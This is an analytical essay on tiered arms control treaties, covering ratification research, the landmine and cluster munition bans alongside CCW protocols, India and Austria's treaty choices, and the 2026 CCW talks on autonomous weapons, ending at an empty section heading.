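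*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) finds that rivalry slowed ratification between 1976 and 2020, with only weak evidence that alliances sped it up. States were slower to join treaties with firmly binding rules. They were faster to join treaties with precise wording and treaties that delegated more authority to outside bodies, so outside supervision on its own did not put them off.

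Wallace's *Regulating Conflict* studied the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977, which are closer to a family with tiers. The conventions protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. The first protocol extends protection to guerrillas and to wars against colonial rule, and the second sets rules for civil wars. By 2000 all but two states had joined the conventions, while many had refused one or both protocols. Wallace found that states with experience of war were more reluctant to ratify, whether they had won or lost. He suggests that their governments wanted to keep some freedom in how they fought the next war.

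### Threats, rivals and votes

Ratification is an imperfect measure of what governments want. A parliament may block a treaty that the government supports, and foreign pressure may force a government to join one it dislikes, as when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (Risse, 2025) instead uses votes in the UN General Assembly. It codes 1,178 resolutions adopted since the Cold War by whether they would strengthen or weaken arms control.

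External threats had no clear overall effect on these votes. Risse thinks two effects may cancel out, because a treaty restricts both a threatened state's weapons and its enemy's. However, smaller states with a major power as a rival supported arms control less. Major powers can shape an agreement to spare their own weapons, so their weaker rivals expect worse terms. The nuclear treaty, with its two classes of member, is an example.

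Risse (2025), in *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, found that governments fighting rebels supported limits on conventional weapons more than others did. Such limits mostly restrict what rebels can obtain, and Risse found this reasoning in the governments' own speeches. Wallace found that war made states less willing to accept the laws of war, but he was studying rules such as the second Geneva protocol, which protects rebels instead of restricting their weapons.

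According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, Risse found that democracies were more supportive of limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. They were more supportive of limits on nuclear weapons only if other democracies had sponsored the resolution.

This measure is limited because a vote in the General Assembly creates no treaty duty. A government can vote for a resolution on landmines and keep its mines, and we would expect some to do so if states use these votes to improve their reputation without changing policy. Risse also cites a study of the mine ban by Gleditsch and three colleagues, which examines behaviour closer to the decision to join a treaty. It found that states that had previously used mines were less committed to the ban, which supports the military need explanation, and that commitment grew with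 the number of signatories, which supports imitation.

### American decisions

In the United States the president can sign a treaty, but ratification needs two-thirds of the senators present. A comparison of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021 found nine refusals, counting treaties that the country left, declined to sign or signed without ratifying. To find combinations of conditions that reliably led to refusal, the comparison scored each decision yes or no on four: a Republican president, a strong conservative group in the Senate, a treaty that was unequal or left out a major power, and a date after the Cold War.

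Two combinations of conditions led to refusal. The first, a Democratic president and an unequal treaty, covers the mine ban in 1997 and the test ban in 1999. The second, a Republican president and a strong conservative group in the Senate, covers the refusal of the cluster munitions convention and the withdrawal from two treaties under Donald Trump. Together with the combinations that led to acceptance, these account for 21 of the 24 decisions.

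The fit is impressive, but with so few cases a pattern could easily appear by chance. Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 possible combinations, and six of these had no cases. Some of the scoring is also debatable. The comparison treats the chemical convention as equal because all the major powers took part, although Russia had not ratified it when the Senate voted. It attributes the American refusal of the mine ban to the absence of China and Russia, but the United States had sought an exception for Korea, so military need and an alliance explain that refusal at least as well.

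*Ratification premium* argues that presidents seen as soft on defence can still overcome Senate opposition to a treaty if they increase military effort in areas it does not cover. Barack Obama, for example, raised his planned spending on modernising nuclear weapons to $85 billion to win Republican votes for New START. A country can therefore join a strict tier despite domestic opposition, but it may have to increase its military effort elsewhere to do so.

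### Signing without ratifying

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examined 128 agreements in a database at Uppsala University. It found no statistically significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and its ratification gap, the share of signatories that had not ratified. Nor was the gap significantly related to whether the agreement had procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether it was bilateral or multilateral. If strict inspections discouraged legislatures from ratifying, agreements with more verification should have a larger gap, but theirs was slightly smaller, if anything.

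This result is weak evidence that verification does not reduce a treaty's membership. The team produced it in April 2026 at a two-day research event, which left little time to check the data or try other measures. A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too crude to find one. Counting mechanisms is crude, since one surprise inspection may worry a government more than three routine reports. The gap is also a crude measure for bilateral treaties, because with only two signatories it can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

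The participation figures are uncertain too. The analysis found that 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, a gap of 25 percent, and that the gap for the nuclear ban was 28 percent. The team's closing note gives lower figures from UN records. In those, 25 of 143 signatories had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty (about 17 percent), and 21 of 95 had not ratified the nuclear ban (about 22 percent).

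A bigger problem for studying tiers is that the gap between signing and ratifying covers only states that signed. India never signed the mine ban, so its refusal does not add to that treaty's gap. Negotiators may also drop unpopular inspections before anyone signs, as they did with biological weapons. Verification would then appear to have little effect on ratification, even if it strongly affected what states were willing to negotiate.

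Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases, not their own data. They also doubt that their result applies fully to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

### One treaty at a time

Most of this research explains whether, or how soon, a state joins a particular treaty. A survival analysis of the mine ban treats India and Iran alike, as states that have not yet joined, even though India has accepted the weaker protocol. Another study counted ratifications of 19 weapons treaties and protocols across 171 countries and found that states with a civil-law tradition, based on written codes, ratified about 9 percent more of them than common-law states did. Although it counted each CCW protocol separately, two states with the same total could still have accepted completely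 different tiers.

The membership lists for the two mine treaties give rough evidence of why states choose one tier over another. Fourteen states belong only to the protocol. Thirteen of them have a hostile neighbour or an unresolved territorial conflict, and the fourteenth, the United States, wanted an exception for Korea. About nine of the 14 are democracies, compared with few of the 21 states outside both treaties. This suggests that threats keep states out of the ban, while regime type has more to do with whether they join either treaty.

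This is only suggestive, because 35 states are too few to separate the causes, and many members of both treaties also have dangerous neighbours. Greece and Türkiye, long-standing rivals, joined the mine ban on the same day in 2003. Each knew the other was giving up its mines, whereas India had no such assurance about Pakistan.

### India and Austria

India and Austria have made very different choices from the same list.

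| Instrument | India | Austria | Likely reason for India's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol; biological and chemical weapons conventions | Yes | Yes | |
| CCW, all protocols and the extension to civil wars | Yes | Yes | |
| Mine Ban Treaty | No | Yes | Military need, threatening neighbours |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | No | Yes | Military need |
| NPT | No | Yes | Military need, threatening neighbours |
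| IAEA Additional Protocol | Yes, in a narrower form | Yes | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No | Yes | Military need |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | No | Yes | Military need, threatening neighbours |
| Arms Trade Treaty | No | Yes | Military need, as a large importer |
| Additional Protocols I and II to the Geneva Conventions | No | Yes | Past wars and insurgencies |

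India, which has fought wars with Pakistan and China, says it needs mines along its borders. It has also refused nuclear agreements on grounds of fairness. It regards the NPT as discriminatory, and it objected that the test ban did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. These objections may be sincere, but they also suited a government that wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons and went on to test them in 1998. China is one of the major powers in Risse's study, so India is the kind of state he expects to be wary of arms control.

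The Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons. The Jakarta Post's *Arms trade treaty at risk of irrelevance* (2022) names India among the large importers reluctant to regulate the trade. India abstained when the UN adopted the treaty in 2013, complaining that it favoured exporters and did too little to keep weapons from terrorists and other armed groups. Risse's work on civil wars would lead one to expect the complaint about armed groups from a government that faces insurgencies.

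Several of the eight reasons do not explain India's choices. India is a democracy by most counts, so its regime type should have led it to join more of these treaties than it has. Regional imitation does not explain its refusal of the mine ban, because Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives and Sri Lanka all belong to it, though India's government may have cared only about what Pakistan and China did. Domestic hurdles do not explain the refusals either, because the government can ratify treaties without a parliamentary vote and never signed the ones it refuses.

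The chance to gain reputation with little sacrifice explains only part of what India accepted. The mines protocol left India's border defences in place but required it to make its mines detectable. India accepted IAEA inspections of selected civilian plants in a deal that opened nuclear trade to it, which fits Herzog's category of benefits that depend on the treaty. It also gave up chemical weapons altogether, under a convention that puts the same duties on every member, and finished destroying its declared stock in 2009. China and Pakistan had both signed the convention before India ratified it. India will evidently accept a strict ban if it can do without the weapon and its rivals are likely to be bound as well.

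Austria has refused nothing on the list. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, a record from the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that in September 2003 Austria accepted the CCW's extension to civil wars. The bans required Austria to destroy its stocks of antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, but almost every reason in the first table favours joining. Austria is a rich democracy with no hostile neighbours, in a region where most states have ratified most treaties, and it is neutral, so it has no ally's weapons to accommodate. Its constitutional law already prohibits nuclear weapons on its territory.

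Many reasons could explain Austria's choices, so we cannot tell from its record alone which of them mattered. Comparing it with similar countries helps. Germany is also a rich Central European democracy and has joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, but it belongs to NATO and has refused the nuclear ban. Finland shared Austria's position outside NATO until 2023, but it has a long border with Russia. It joined the mine ban 13 years after the treaty took effect and left after judging that the threat from Russia had grown.

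## Whether a weak tier helps or hinders a strict one

India, Austria and the other states compared so far chose among treaties that already existed. Governments designing a new family of treaties must decide whether to include a weak tier, which could reduce restraint overall if it gives hesitant governments an excuse to avoid the strict one.

### Strictness against breadth

A stricter treaty will usually attract fewer members, and those members will have more to gain by cheating. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) studied this incentive to cheat in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Downs and his co-authors replied that states may comply only because most treaties require little of them.

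They call a treaty's strictness its "depth". In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. The victim can retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a time. Sustaining a 5 percent cut requires the threat of two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so the threatened retaliation must last longer. Even if the victim would retaliate forever, the largest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37 percent.

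Downs and colleagues suggest that one way to get a deeper treaty is to leave out states that would often have to break it. This might explain why many deep agreements have few members. But they wrote that "we do not know" whether states must choose between depth and broad membership.

By 1998 the same three scholars were more confident, and claimed that agreements that start small tend to become deeper. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this conclusion to their assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. He imagines eleven countries ranked from least to most by how much each wants to pollute. The members vote on a single limit, and the median member gets its preferred level. That is the sixth country's level if all eleven belong, but the third country's, which is stricter, if only the five cleanest do. Each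 reluctant country that joins therefore loosens the limit for every member.

In Gilligan's model, countries bargain over a treaty that can give each member a different limit. A reluctant country can then join on easy terms without loosening the limits on others, so the trade-off between wide membership and strict limits disappears. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, set different emission levels for different members. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can remain where members need one common policy, as with a shared currency.

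A weapons ban gets part of its force from every member following the same rule. The mine ban's negotiators could have kept the United States in by granting the exception it wanted for Korea, but other governments with hostile borders might then have demanded exceptions too. With tiers, each treaty keeps one rule for all its members, and a state that cannot accept the strict treaty can join the weaker one.

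Having a few tiers is also a compromise between a single agreement and tailored ones, each of which has a drawback that Thompson and Verdier identify in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A single agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance is for that state. Tailored agreements avoid this waste, but governments have to negotiate many of them.

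The evidence on whether agreements trade depth for wider membership is mixed, and much of it comes from economics. A study of regional economic organisations found no relationship between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group first negotiates a trade agreement, because its members want different things, but they expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the usual account of the trade-off is too simple because depth has several dimensions. Onderco and Vignoli found that firmly binding rules slowed ratification of disarmament treaties but that giving more authority to outside bodies did not, which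 supports this view.

### Ten states and two tiers

A small example shows what a second tier can add and how it can fail. Suppose ten states will accept at most 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of restraint. A treaty that requires *s* units attracts every state whose limit is at least *s*, which gives it 11 − *s* members:

*total restraint = s × (11 − s)*

A treaty at strictness 1 attracts all ten states but yields only 10 units. A treaty at strictness 10 attracts only one state and also yields 10 units. The best single treaty has a strictness of 5 or 6 and yields 30.

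Now suppose negotiators offer a weak tier at 3 and a strict tier at 7, and each state joins the strictest tier it can accept.

| States | Single treaty at 5 | Tiers at 3 and 7 | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Outside | Outside | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Outside | 3 units each | +6 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 units each | 3 units each | −4 |
| 7 to 10 | 5 units each | 7 units each | +8 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | +10 |

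States 5 and 6 do less than they would under the single treaty, but the others do enough extra to raise the total. If every state had its own limit, as Gilligan's model allows, the total could reach 55.

The total of 40 units depends on states 7 to 10 choosing the strict tier when an easier one is available. Each state that drops to the weak tier reduces the total by 4. If two drop, 32 units remain, still more than the single treaty yields. If three drop, only 28 remain, and the negotiators would have done better with one treaty.

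The calculation changes if the strict treaty already exists. On its own, a treaty at 7 has four members and yields 28 units. A new weak tier at 3 would bring in states 3 to 6 and add 12 units. It would take three states dropping down to cancel this gain and four to make the result worse than before. In general, adding a weak tier to an existing strict one raises the total if:

*new members × weak level > states that drop × (strict level − weak level)*

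Obligations in real treaties are not measured in comparable units, and a total means little if one unrestrained state can cause the harm alone. The example also assumes that each state's limit never changes. Supporters of weak tiers expect membership to raise those limits over time, while critics expect a weak tier to reduce the pressure that would have raised them.

### A step upward

Governments may learn from a weak tier. An army that has to map, fence and clear its minefields finds out what they cost, and may decide it can manage without them. Compliance can also become a habit as officers train under the rules and officials report on them every year. A weak tier also sets minimum rules for states that refuse anything stricter.

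The clearest evidence is that a weak tier can keep some limits on states that leave the strict one, since the protocol still binds the five states that left the mine ban. All five had accepted the protocol before they joined the ban. This fits the idea that a weak tier leads states toward a strict one, though they may have accepted the protocol first only because it was easier.

Other changes in membership give the idea little support. Since the start of 2025, only Lebanon has moved from the protocol alone to both treaties, while five states have moved in the opposite direction. Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined the ban without the protocol, as 68 other current members have done, so states don't need to join the protocol first. Joining the protocol also doesn't reliably lead states to join the ban. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States have all belonged to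 the protocol for more than twenty years without doing so.

Most states moved from the Geneva Protocol to a full ban on chemical weapons, but only after nearly seventy years and a change of policy by the superpowers.

A campaign for a strict tier can also improve the weak one. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, writes that governments strengthened the mines protocol in 1996 when it became clear that campaigners had enough public support to push through a ban. If so, the campaign for a ban helped make India's mines detectable, even though India refused to join the ban.

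### Diverting the pressure

Governments sometimes create a weak tier to avoid a strict one. An archival study of the 1980 convention, based on British, American, French, Mexican and Red Cross records, calls this "deflective cooperation". A government opposes a proposed rule but does not want the blame for blocking it, so it joins the negotiations and steers them towards something weaker.

From 1968 a coalition led by Sweden, Mexico, Austria and Yugoslavia pressed for bans on weapons such as napalm, landmines and cluster bombs. It had a majority in the UN General Assembly, which passed a Swedish-led resolution in 1972 by 81 votes to 3. British diplomats had a rival text but did not put it to a vote because they expected to lose heavily. The United States and Britain opposed bans but did not want to look inhumane, especially while the West and the Soviet bloc were competing for the support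 of newly independent countries.

The sceptics first worked to separate the weapons question from a Geneva conference that was revising the laws of war. About 125 delegations attended, and a two-thirds majority could decide. The sceptics had the real discussion moved to meetings of government experts in Lucerne and Lugano. These meetings could not adopt rules, and only about 45 delegations came. The Red Cross chose the cities for financial reasons, but British diplomats privately favoured them because Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat leading the campaign, would find it harder to gather supporters there. Many of the poorer countries that did attend lacked the technical experts to answer Western studies in defence of the weapons.

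In late 1974 Soviet delegates approached the Americans about coordinating tactics, and the two sides began to work together. By then Western governments had decided that they would lose credibility if they only criticised Sweden's proposals. Britain helped draft rules on the use of mines, and the Netherlands helped draft rules on incendiary weapons. The Western group also backed a Swiss proposal to ban weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Reportedly no state possessed such weapons, and the ban became Protocol I. In 1977 a British defence official described the ideal as appearing to help while ensuring that the work "makes no real progress".

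The coalition won some concessions. A week before the negotiations ended, the United States accepted limits on incendiary weapons that it had long opposed, and the Soviet Union followed. Mexican delegates devised the two-protocol minimum and pushed for the system of review conferences, which gave states a way to reopen the weak convention. The first review led to the laser protocol, the amended mines protocol and, indirectly, the mine ban.

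These records are strong evidence of what British officials intended and good evidence of what American officials intended. They cannot show that a mine ban would otherwise have come sooner. *Changing History?* (2017), a study of arms control since the Cold War, argues that political conditions in the 1970s gave small states no chance of winning such a ban against the superpowers, and that governments disagreed about whether self-destructing mines would solve the problem. On that view, there was little pressure for a ban that officials could have diverted.

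In 1977 a Mexican proposal for a permanent commission to review weapons won 59 votes to 32, just short of two-thirds. Its supporters might have been able to vote through a ban on some weapons, but probably without any major power as a member. The governments that wrote the mine ban accepted that limitation twenty years later, but it is hard to know whether such a treaty would have had the same effect during the Cold War.

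Opponents of the draft protocol on cluster munitions, which was rejected in 2011, feared that a weaker treaty would draw support away from the ban. Fifteen years later, none of the draft's five best-known backers (the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel) has joined the ban, so the protocol probably would not have kept any of them from joining. It could still have done harm by making newer cluster munitions look acceptable and by giving members of the ban such as Lithuania a more respectable alternative, although Lithuania left the ban without one.

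### Whether the mine ban replaced the protocol

If a weak tier loses enough credibility, campaigners may be able to replace it with a strict one. Cottrell (2009), in *Legitimacy and Institutional Replacement*, says this happened with landmines. He defines legitimacy as the belief that an institution ought to be obeyed. By his account, campaigners attacked the legitimacy of the 1980 convention until the debate shifted from controlling mines to abolishing them, which made a new treaty possible. The mine ban then "replaced" Protocol II, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations and the World Trade Organization replaced GATT, the earlier trade agreement.

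Cottrell's account of how the ban came about is persuasive. The amended protocol disappointed its critics so badly that many governments were willing to leave the forum that produced it. But the ban did not replace the protocol as law. The League dissolved itself in 1946, whereas the amended protocol took effect a year after governments signed the ban. It reached the twenty acceptances it needed only in mid-1998, so more than 80 of its 106 parties in the 2025 count accepted it after the ban opened for signature. Many of these governments belonged to the ban or later joined it, and 92 states now belong to both.

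The word fits better if it refers to reputation. Campaigners and much of the public came to treat abolition as the proper standard, and a government that relies on the protocol now has to explain why it has not gone further. Even this is less true now than in 2009. For Finland and Poland, the protocol is once again the only treaty with detailed rules on how they may lay antipersonnel mines.

The ban also changed what its members wanted from the protocol. In 2000, some of them objected to the American proposal for more reliable self-destructing mines. India and China would have had to decide whether to accept the tighter rule, but the ban's members had already given up the weapon. A strict tier can therefore hinder a weak one by drawing away governments that might otherwise have worked to improve it.

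### Whether a strict tier changes states outside it

A strict tier could have more effect than its membership suggests if non-members also follow its rules. Bower (2011) makes this case for the mine ban in *Authority in the Breach?*. He examines whether non-members act as the ban requires and how they justify themselves when they do not.

Bower found that 17 states had used antipersonnel mines between 1997 and 1999. Only one of them, Senegal, had already ratified the ban. By 2010 Myanmar was the only government still known to be laying mines. Armed conflict remained common, so a decline in war could not explain the change. Bower also noted that almost every state outside the ban had accepted that mines are a humanitarian problem. A Chinese delegate said in 2003 that his government applauded the ban's objective, and no state had voted against the yearly UN resolution urging all states to join.

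Governments give up little by making such statements, as Risse's study of UN votes also suggests. But Bower thinks the statements matter because they open a government to criticism when its policy doesn't match them. Six years later, *Changing History?* similarly found that many powerful non-members had generally complied with the ban.

Events since then have weakened the argument. Human Rights Watch now lists four governments outside the ban as mine users, including Russia. Bower cited Finland, Lebanon and Poland as states that had not laid mines on their borders despite historically aggressive neighbours. Lebanon has since joined the ban, which supports his argument. Finland and Poland also joined, but both later left.

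The United States is a useful test because it belongs to the protocol, has never joined the ban, and has changed its policy many times.

| Year | President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Bill Clinton | Calls at the United Nations for their eventual elimination |
| 1998 | Bill Clinton | Plans to join the ban by 2006 if the military finds suitable alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the plan to join; will stop using mines that do not self-destruct or deactivate after 2010 |
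| 2014 | Barack Obama | Gives up use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | Allows commanders to use self-destructing mines elsewhere |
| 2022 | Joe Biden | Restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Joe Biden | Announces transfers to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Removes the geographical limit again |

Bower found no confirmed American use of these mines after the 1991 Gulf War, even in the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The US government later acknowledged using a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. This is remarkable restraint for a country that kept millions of mines and had no duty to give them up.

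However, the restraint may also have had other causes. It began several years before the treaty existed, and Congress had already stopped exports in 1992. American forces also expected to advance quickly, and minefields can obstruct the army that lays them. The table gives better evidence of the ban's influence. Obama and Biden adopted rules close to the ban's everywhere except Korea, and it is hard to explain why they drew the line there unless they were using the ban as a standard.

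The same table shows how easily that influence can be undone. Both Trump administrations reversed the policy without asking Congress or notifying a treaty partner. Bower expected the stigma around mines to leave any decision to use them to the most senior officials, making renewed use less likely, but the 2020 and 2025 policies left it to regional commanders. Biden also supplied mines to an ally at war, even though he had accepted most of the ban's limits on American forces.

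The United States stayed in the protocol throughout these changes. Even the most permissive policies in the table favour self-destructing mines, which the protocol allows, and Bush's plan to stop using long-lasting mines went further than the protocol requires. The ban seems to have encouraged some presidents to go beyond the protocol's minimum, which none of them tried to escape. This suggests that the two treaties can support each other in the same country, though American commanders may have preferred self-destructing mines anyway.

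### Choosing between forums

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a group of institutions that cover the same subject, with none in charge of the others. The mine treaties form a small regime complex, and the nuclear agreements form a much larger one.

Those who see advantages in this arrangement emphasise its flexibility. Governments can agree on one part of a problem without waiting for a single treaty that covers everything. If talks stall in one forum, they can continue in another, and states can add new agreements as weapons change. The mine and cluster munitions bans exist because their supporters could leave a forum where any participant could block agreement.

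Critics reply that powerful governments can use the same freedom to take a problem wherever the rules suit them. These governments also have enough diplomats and technical experts to attend many meetings at once, while smaller countries often do not, as the Lucerne and Lugano meetings showed. The agreements may also contradict one another because they have no common authority, and a government accused of breaking one can defend itself by citing another.

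Moving a negotiation to another forum does not always work, even for a major power. In the early 1970s, Western governments tried and failed to send the weapons question to a small, consensus-based disarmament committee in Geneva. The Pentagon thought starting negotiations there made sense only if the United States was prepared to ban the weapons. In the 1990s, according to *Changing History?*, the United States wanted to negotiate on mines in that committee's successor, the Conference on Disarmament, but Canada and its partners went ahead elsewhere. The United States did get the CCW to negotiate on cluster munitions, but not to adopt a protocol.

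*Changing History?* argues that sceptical governments learned from the mine ban and worked harder to weaken later agreements. The cluster munitions convention exempts some advanced weapons and has fewer members than the mine ban. Small states had shown that they could move a negotiation to another forum, but they still had to soften the text if they wanted militarily important countries to join.

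Moving to another forum helps most when the states that move can achieve something useful alone. Countries that destroy their landmines make their own fields safer whether or not the United States joins them. But when states without nuclear weapons write a ban that no nuclear power accepts, the existing arsenals don't shrink. Such a treaty can reduce the danger from those arsenals only if it changes the behaviour of states outside it. The American record on mines suggests that this influence is real but easy to reverse.

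## Autonomous weapons: the choice between a protocol and a separate treaty

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The general laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed new rules within the CCW since 2014. Most now want a treaty, but the United States and Russia do not, and either can block a CCW protocol.

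### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Supporters of a treaty mostly favour the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those that attack people directly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Under those rules, an army could not use a drone that finds and kills enemy soldiers on its own. It might still use an autonomous weapon against incoming missiles, subject to limits.

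Both kinds of rule need a definition, and the CCW's expert group agreed on a working one in September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do. Delegations had rejected wording about a system's purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. The laser protocol, by contrast, covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. A drone that soldiers normally fly by remote control could fall within the new definition if it can also choose and attack targets on its own.

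According to the chair, whether the definition covers a weapon also depends on how specifically people choose its targets. A weapon may fall outside the definition if officers send it against a particular enemy formation they have identified, but the definition covers a weapon sent to attack any armoured vehicle it finds, because the weapon then selects which vehicles to hit.

Negotiators could turn this approach into two tiers of membership by putting the restrictions in a CCW protocol and the prohibitions in a separate treaty. A military power might then accept duties on testing and human control without giving up weapons that target people.

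A state that joined only a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still build others to attack vehicles or ships, with no specific treaty rules on how to test or supervise them. This kind of gap matters less with the two mine treaties, because a state that has given up antipersonnel mines has little need for rules on where to lay them. To close the gap, the autonomous weapons ban would have to repeat the protocol's restrictions, or make membership nested by requiring its members to join the protocol too.

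### Agreed elements with no agreed legal force

The definition is part of a set of "elements of an instrument" that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements also cover human control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability.

Delegations could agree on this text partly because they left its legal force unsettled. Türkiye said that the word "must" in the elements only reflects duties that each state already has. It also said the group's work should not become a basis for a binding instrument, while Austria wanted it to become one. Days later, at a preparatory meeting, Austria called the elements a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But it complained that the group had deleted important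 paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

Human control was one of the harder subjects. In an earlier round, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia called it subjective, and the United States said the laws of war did not require it. The group settled on "control and human judgment". Türkiye reads this as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant human control. France and the United States said the experts still had to work out when a state should review the legality of a weapon it has modified. For weapons that run on software, that could mean after any significant update.

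### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while campaigners thought one year was enough. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

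The United States, Russia and Israel objected that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep human control. The ICRC, however, thinks existing law does not deal adequately with the particular risks of these weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and it is hard to see how a commander can do so without being able to predict what the weapon will attack.

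Procedure took up much of the week. Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking, and Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference never formally reviewed the convention and its existing protocols.

Delegates agreed after 4 a.m. on 21 November that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate.

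Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. There has been some progress since the 2021 review conference, which agreed only to spend ten days the following year considering proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for that result. The experts now have an agreed text to turn into an instrument. But the group has worked by consensus, so one government could probably block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

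### Votes at the United Nations

The opponents are a small minority in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on an autonomous weapons resolution every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding and the opponents have changed. The 2023 resolution mainly called for a report and for states' views. Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against it, according to the United Nations, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

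Some governments that vote for negotiations have not called for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument that August. By that count, at least 33 of the 163 governments that voted yes in October had not called for one.

Support also depends on what a rule would restrict. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight where AI is used in nuclear command systems. Britain, France, the United States and Russia all voted against, according to United Nations records. Yet in October 2026 France was one of 50 countries that described human control over the use of force as urgent.

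### The argument for a CCW protocol

A protocol could bind the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW and accept it as the place to discuss these weapons. Several governments outside the main opposing group also want to keep the work there. South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, warned at the preparatory meeting that moving to other forums could deepen divisions. South Korea said that rules on autonomous weapons will be practical and effective only if all the major states take part.

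The laser protocol gives this argument some support, because the United States dropped its opposition in 1995 and joined the consensus. But few armies had blinding lasers to give up. Armies already see uses for autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) cites growing reports that forces are testing and deploying them.

Supporters could start negotiations without unanimity, because a majority of the parties, 65, can call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots pointed out before the review conference that 66 parties had accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, though some of them might hesitate to call a conference against American and Russian opposition. France and Germany, for example, backed the draft in a joint paper but later proposed leaving its legal force open.

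Such a conference would still need consensus to adopt the protocol, but it could force opponents to reject a finished text in public. Some governments find that harder than objecting to a mandate, though Russia and the United States have shown little sign that it would deter them.

### The argument for a separate treaty

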